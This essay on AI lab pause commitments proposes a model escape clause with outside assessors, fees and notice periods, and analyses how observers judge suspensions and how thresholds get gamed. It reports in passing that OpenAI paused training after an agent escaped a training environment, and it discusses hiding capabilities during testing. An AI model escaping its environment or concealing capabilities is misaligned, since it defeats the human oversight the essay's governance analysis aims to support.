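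Pressure to specify the terms grew that autumn. In a statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the labs to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately. A week later, Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that Sam Altman had talked to OpenAI's staff about a coordinated voluntary pause, though rivals might be hard to persuade.

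OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, then suggested a number that labs could share, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. The number is *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln *p*)

Here *p* is the probability the model gave to each word, or piece of a word, that actually came next. A model that always gives the right word a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8. If that probability rises to 1/4, the perplexity falls to 4.

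On November 30, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. A lab would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient before passing each limit. They wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, and that every leading lab should be willing to commit to the same. They also revealed that OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped a training environment. But Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that ignored it.

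The 2023 paper *Coordinated Pausing* had outlined more detailed conditions for starting and ending a joint pause. If a lab's model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, the lab stops the relevant work, and other labs are told so that they can stop similar work too. They resume only after analysing the capability and putting adequate precautions in place. The paper cites a survey in which 93 percent of 51 experts agreed that labs should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities, though the experts gave up nothing by agreeing.

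The table gives each clause one point for fully meeting a criterion and half a point for partly meeting it.

| Clause | Observable trigger | Outside decider | Duties | Cost | Way back | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's rival provision, 2025 | Half: a release is public, but OpenAI judges the safeguards | No | Yes | No | No | 1½ |
| Anthropic's Appendix A | No: it needs evidence about unreleased models | Half: its Trust must approve if rivals' risks are a major reason to proceed | Yes | No | Half: the duty to delay returns if the scenario does | 2 |
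| Support for a joint pause, mid-2026 | No | No | No | No | No | 0 |
| OpenAI's shared limits, November 2026 | Half: it names a measure but no level | No | No | No | Half: a lab may move on once it proves its safeguards | 1 |

None of them attaches a cost beyond bad publicity, which Anthropic has already survived once.

### A model clause

A clause could meet all five criteria. For a promise not to release models past a certain capability threshold without specified safeguards, it might read:

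> The lab may suspend this commitment only on these terms:
>
> 1. A competitor has released a model past the same threshold, and testers have obtained the prohibited help from it in at least 100 of 200 standard attempts.
> 2. An outside assessor runs the tests and publishes the result within 30 days. The lab appoints the assessor for a fixed term and cannot dismiss it for an unwelcome result.
> 3. Before going ahead, the lab tells its staff, its board, regulators and the public that it is proceeding without safeguards it considers necessary. It keeps its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's.
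> 4. For every 90 days of suspension, the lab pays 2 percent of its previous year's revenue into a safety research fund that it does not control.
> 5. The suspension ends after 90 days unless the assessor repeats the tests and gets the same result. When the suspension ends, the lab withdraws the model until the specified safeguards are ready.
>
> An amendment that weakens these terms takes effect one year after the lab publishes it.

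The final sentence is there because Anthropic amended its old policy instead of using the escape clause. If that policy had required a year's notice, the amendment of February 24, 2026 would not have taken effect until February 2027. The pause commitment would still have been in force in November, when the company announced it had reached its new threshold for automated research. A notice period also makes a lab wait a year to correct a mistaken promise, which is a good reason to keep such promises narrow.

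The size of the fee is a guess. A lab with $500 million in revenue, the level at which California's law begins to apply in full, would pay $10 million for each 90 days, ten times the law's maximum fine for a violation. If the fee is too low, the lab will suspend the promise whenever the assessor allows it, but if the fee is too high, the lab may prefer to break the promise outright. The lab could place the first payment with a third party when it adopts the clause, so that it can't suspend the promise and then refuse to pay.

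### What the clause tells an observer

Suppose the observer is 70 percent sure that a lab is steady. If the assessor has confirmed the trigger, steady labs would suspend the promise 90 percent of the time, and opportunistic labs always would. The likelihood ratio is 0.9, so a suspension lowers her confidence only to 68 percent. If the assessor has not confirmed the trigger, steady labs would suspend the promise 2 percent of the time and opportunistic labs 40 percent. The ratio is then 0.05, and a suspension lowers her confidence to 10 percent.

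To see how much the clause adds, suppose there is no clause and nobody checks whether the trigger condition holds, which it does 30 percent of the time. Steady labs then suspend 28 percent of the time overall (30 percent of 90 plus 70 percent of 2), and opportunistic labs 58 percent.

| What the observer knows | Steady labs suspend | Opportunistic labs suspend | Belief if the lab suspends | Belief if it holds |
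|---|---|---|---|---|
| The assessor confirmed the trigger | 90% | 100% | 68% | 100% |
| The assessor did not confirm it | 2% | 40% | 10% | 79% |
| There is no clause | 28% | 58% | 53% | 80% |

Without the clause, every suspension lowers her confidence to 53 percent, which is too low for a lab that had a good reason and far too high for one that didn't. The 100 percent in the first row follows from assuming that an opportunist never keeps its commitment when it has an excuse to suspend it. If it did so one time in a hundred, the figure would be 96 percent.

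Her forecast changes in the same way. She first gives the lab an 87 percent chance of keeping the promise when it has no excuse to break it. She lowers that to 86 percent after a confirmed suspension, or to 64 percent after an unexcused one.

Most of this gain disappears if the lab itself decides whether the condition holds. An opportunistic lab would then claim the excuse every time it suspended the commitment, while a steady lab would claim it only when it was true. Steady labs would invoke the clause 27 percent of the time and opportunistic labs 58 percent, and each use would lower the observer's confidence to 52 percent, no better than with no clause at all. By this estimate, having an outsider decide matters more than any other part of the clause, and labs have been slowest to write that part.

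### Can anyone observe a rival's safeguards?

Karnofsky wrote that it is very hard for Anthropic to know how well competitors control their risks, and hard even to know what competitors' models can do while they are in training or used only internally. He worried that a promise to pause unless rivals proved their safety could force Anthropic into a very damaging step that nobody thought wise.

The model clause avoids part of this problem by covering only models that a competitor has released, which an assessor can test like any other customer. It also reverses the burden of proof in Appendix A, so a lack of evidence keeps the promise in force. However, a lab could remain bound while a rival secretly used a more dangerous model. Karnofsky suggested that Anthropic would offer strong evidence about its own safeguards privately if it could not publish it, and an assessor trusted by several labs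 could receive such evidence from all of them. Until rivals agree to share this evidence, no clause can deal properly with unreleased models.

Assessors will also make mistakes. Suppose they confirm 90 percent of true triggers and 10 percent of false ones. If the condition really holds in 30 percent of cases, about one confirmation in five is wrong. The observer can still judge the lab fairly, because the lab relied on a published finding in good faith. But the public loses a safeguard for no good reason, so the 90-day repeat test is worth its expense.

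### Gaming the threshold

Any number that decides whether a company may sell its product gives people a reason to manipulate it. A lab could stop training just short of a threshold, or test a model in a way that hides what it can do. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, so a low score doesn't show whether the model has safeguards. A model also scores better on text it has already seen, and labs can compare scores only if they use the same text and measure its length in the same units.

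Competitors could also try to game the model clause. One might add a crude filter and claim that its safeguards were comparable, so the trigger depends on how often testers get past the filter, and the assessor needs some test questions that no lab has seen. The cut-off at half of 200 attempts is still arbitrary. If a rival's filter failed 49 percent of the time, the lab would still be bound, although few people would call that filter safe.

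Good thresholds also go out of date. Anthropic has rewritten its definition of automated AI research twice since February, and acknowledges in its changelog that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". The Bank of England had decades of unemployment data and still misjudged how soon unemployment would reach its threshold. A lab can reduce this problem by setting thresholds for a year at a time and renewing them before they expire, much as Australia's central bank did with its purchases of longer-term bonds.

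### Telling opponents how hard to push

When a lab publishes the conditions under which it will drop a commitment, anyone who wants it dropped can try to create those conditions. If the Pentagon had known that Anthropic would drop its limits on surveillance once it stood to lose $3 billion, the Pentagon could have threatened it with a loss of that size.

A rival lab gains when a careful lab stays paused, so it has little reason to trigger a clause that would let the careful lab resume. It is more likely to keep its safeguards just good enough to hold the careful lab to its promise. That is a nuisance for the careful lab, but the clause still gives the rival a reason to maintain some safeguards.

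Obstfeld's trap is the greater danger, since labs that expect each other to give way may all prepare to do the same. The model clause makes this less likely because a lab can suspend its promise only after a rival has actually released an unprotected model, not when it merely expects the rival to cheat. The clause doesn't excuse the first lab to release such a model. A lab that waits for the evidence will lose at least the weeks the assessor needs, and some labs will not accept that delay if the leaders are only weeks apart.

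A lab deciding whether to publish a threshold should therefore consider where the pressure comes from. It can safely name events that nobody would cause just to release it from its promise, as governments on the gold standard could name war. It should not say how severe a threat would have to be for it to give in.

### Karnofsky's doubt

Karnofsky has written a private document about when pausing unilaterally might be right. But he has "very low confidence" that he could turn this into conditions precise enough for a commitment, because so much depends on politics and on whether the evidence is still in the "grey zone", where a lab can prove neither safety nor danger.

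He is probably right about a long pause intended to change government policy. Nobody could have written a good trigger for that in 2023, and a lab that tried today would probably choose a bad one. His argument is weaker against a short delay with a narrow purpose. A promise not to release a model until named filters pass a named test does not depend on politics in Washington, and its escape clause needs to cover only a few foreseeable ways in which waiting could become pointless. The clause can be incomplete, because if something unforeseen happens, the lab can break the promise and explain why, and observers can decide how much of the excuse to accept.

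Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, could also publish his document as a forecast instead of a commitment. If the circumstances he describes came about, Anthropic would not have to pause, but outsiders could compare its decision with what he had expected. If the company carried on, it would have to explain what he had missed.

### Promises that suit a stated threshold

| Promise | Should it have a stated threshold? | Reason |
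|---|---|---|
| Publishing test results, protecting whistleblowers | No, apart from legal limits on disclosure | A rival's carelessness doesn't make honesty harder |
| Keeping filters on released models | Yes | Outsiders can test a rival's released model |
| Delaying a release or training run until named safeguards are ready | Yes, for a fixed term | The lab can define both the delay and its end |
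| Pausing alone for as long as the danger lasts | Not yet | The right conditions depend too much on politics and evidence |
| Joining an industry-wide pause | Yes, and it is useless without one | Each lab needs to know when the others must stop |
| Refusing certain uses to a government or customer | No | A published price tells the other side what to threaten |

A training delay like the one Anthropic announced in November is a good candidate for the third row. Before its next delay, the company could name the security controls and alignment tests that the model must pass, ask an outside assessor to confirm the results, and state what a competitor would have to do for Anthropic to resume early.

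OpenAI could start by adding a number to its proposal for an industry-wide pause. It has already published its perplexity scores, so it could name the score at which it would pause if Anthropic and Google DeepMind agreed to do the same, and the assessor whose findings it would accept. This would still bind nobody until the others agreed. But if they refused these specific terms, observers would learn more than they would from another statement in favour of pausing together.
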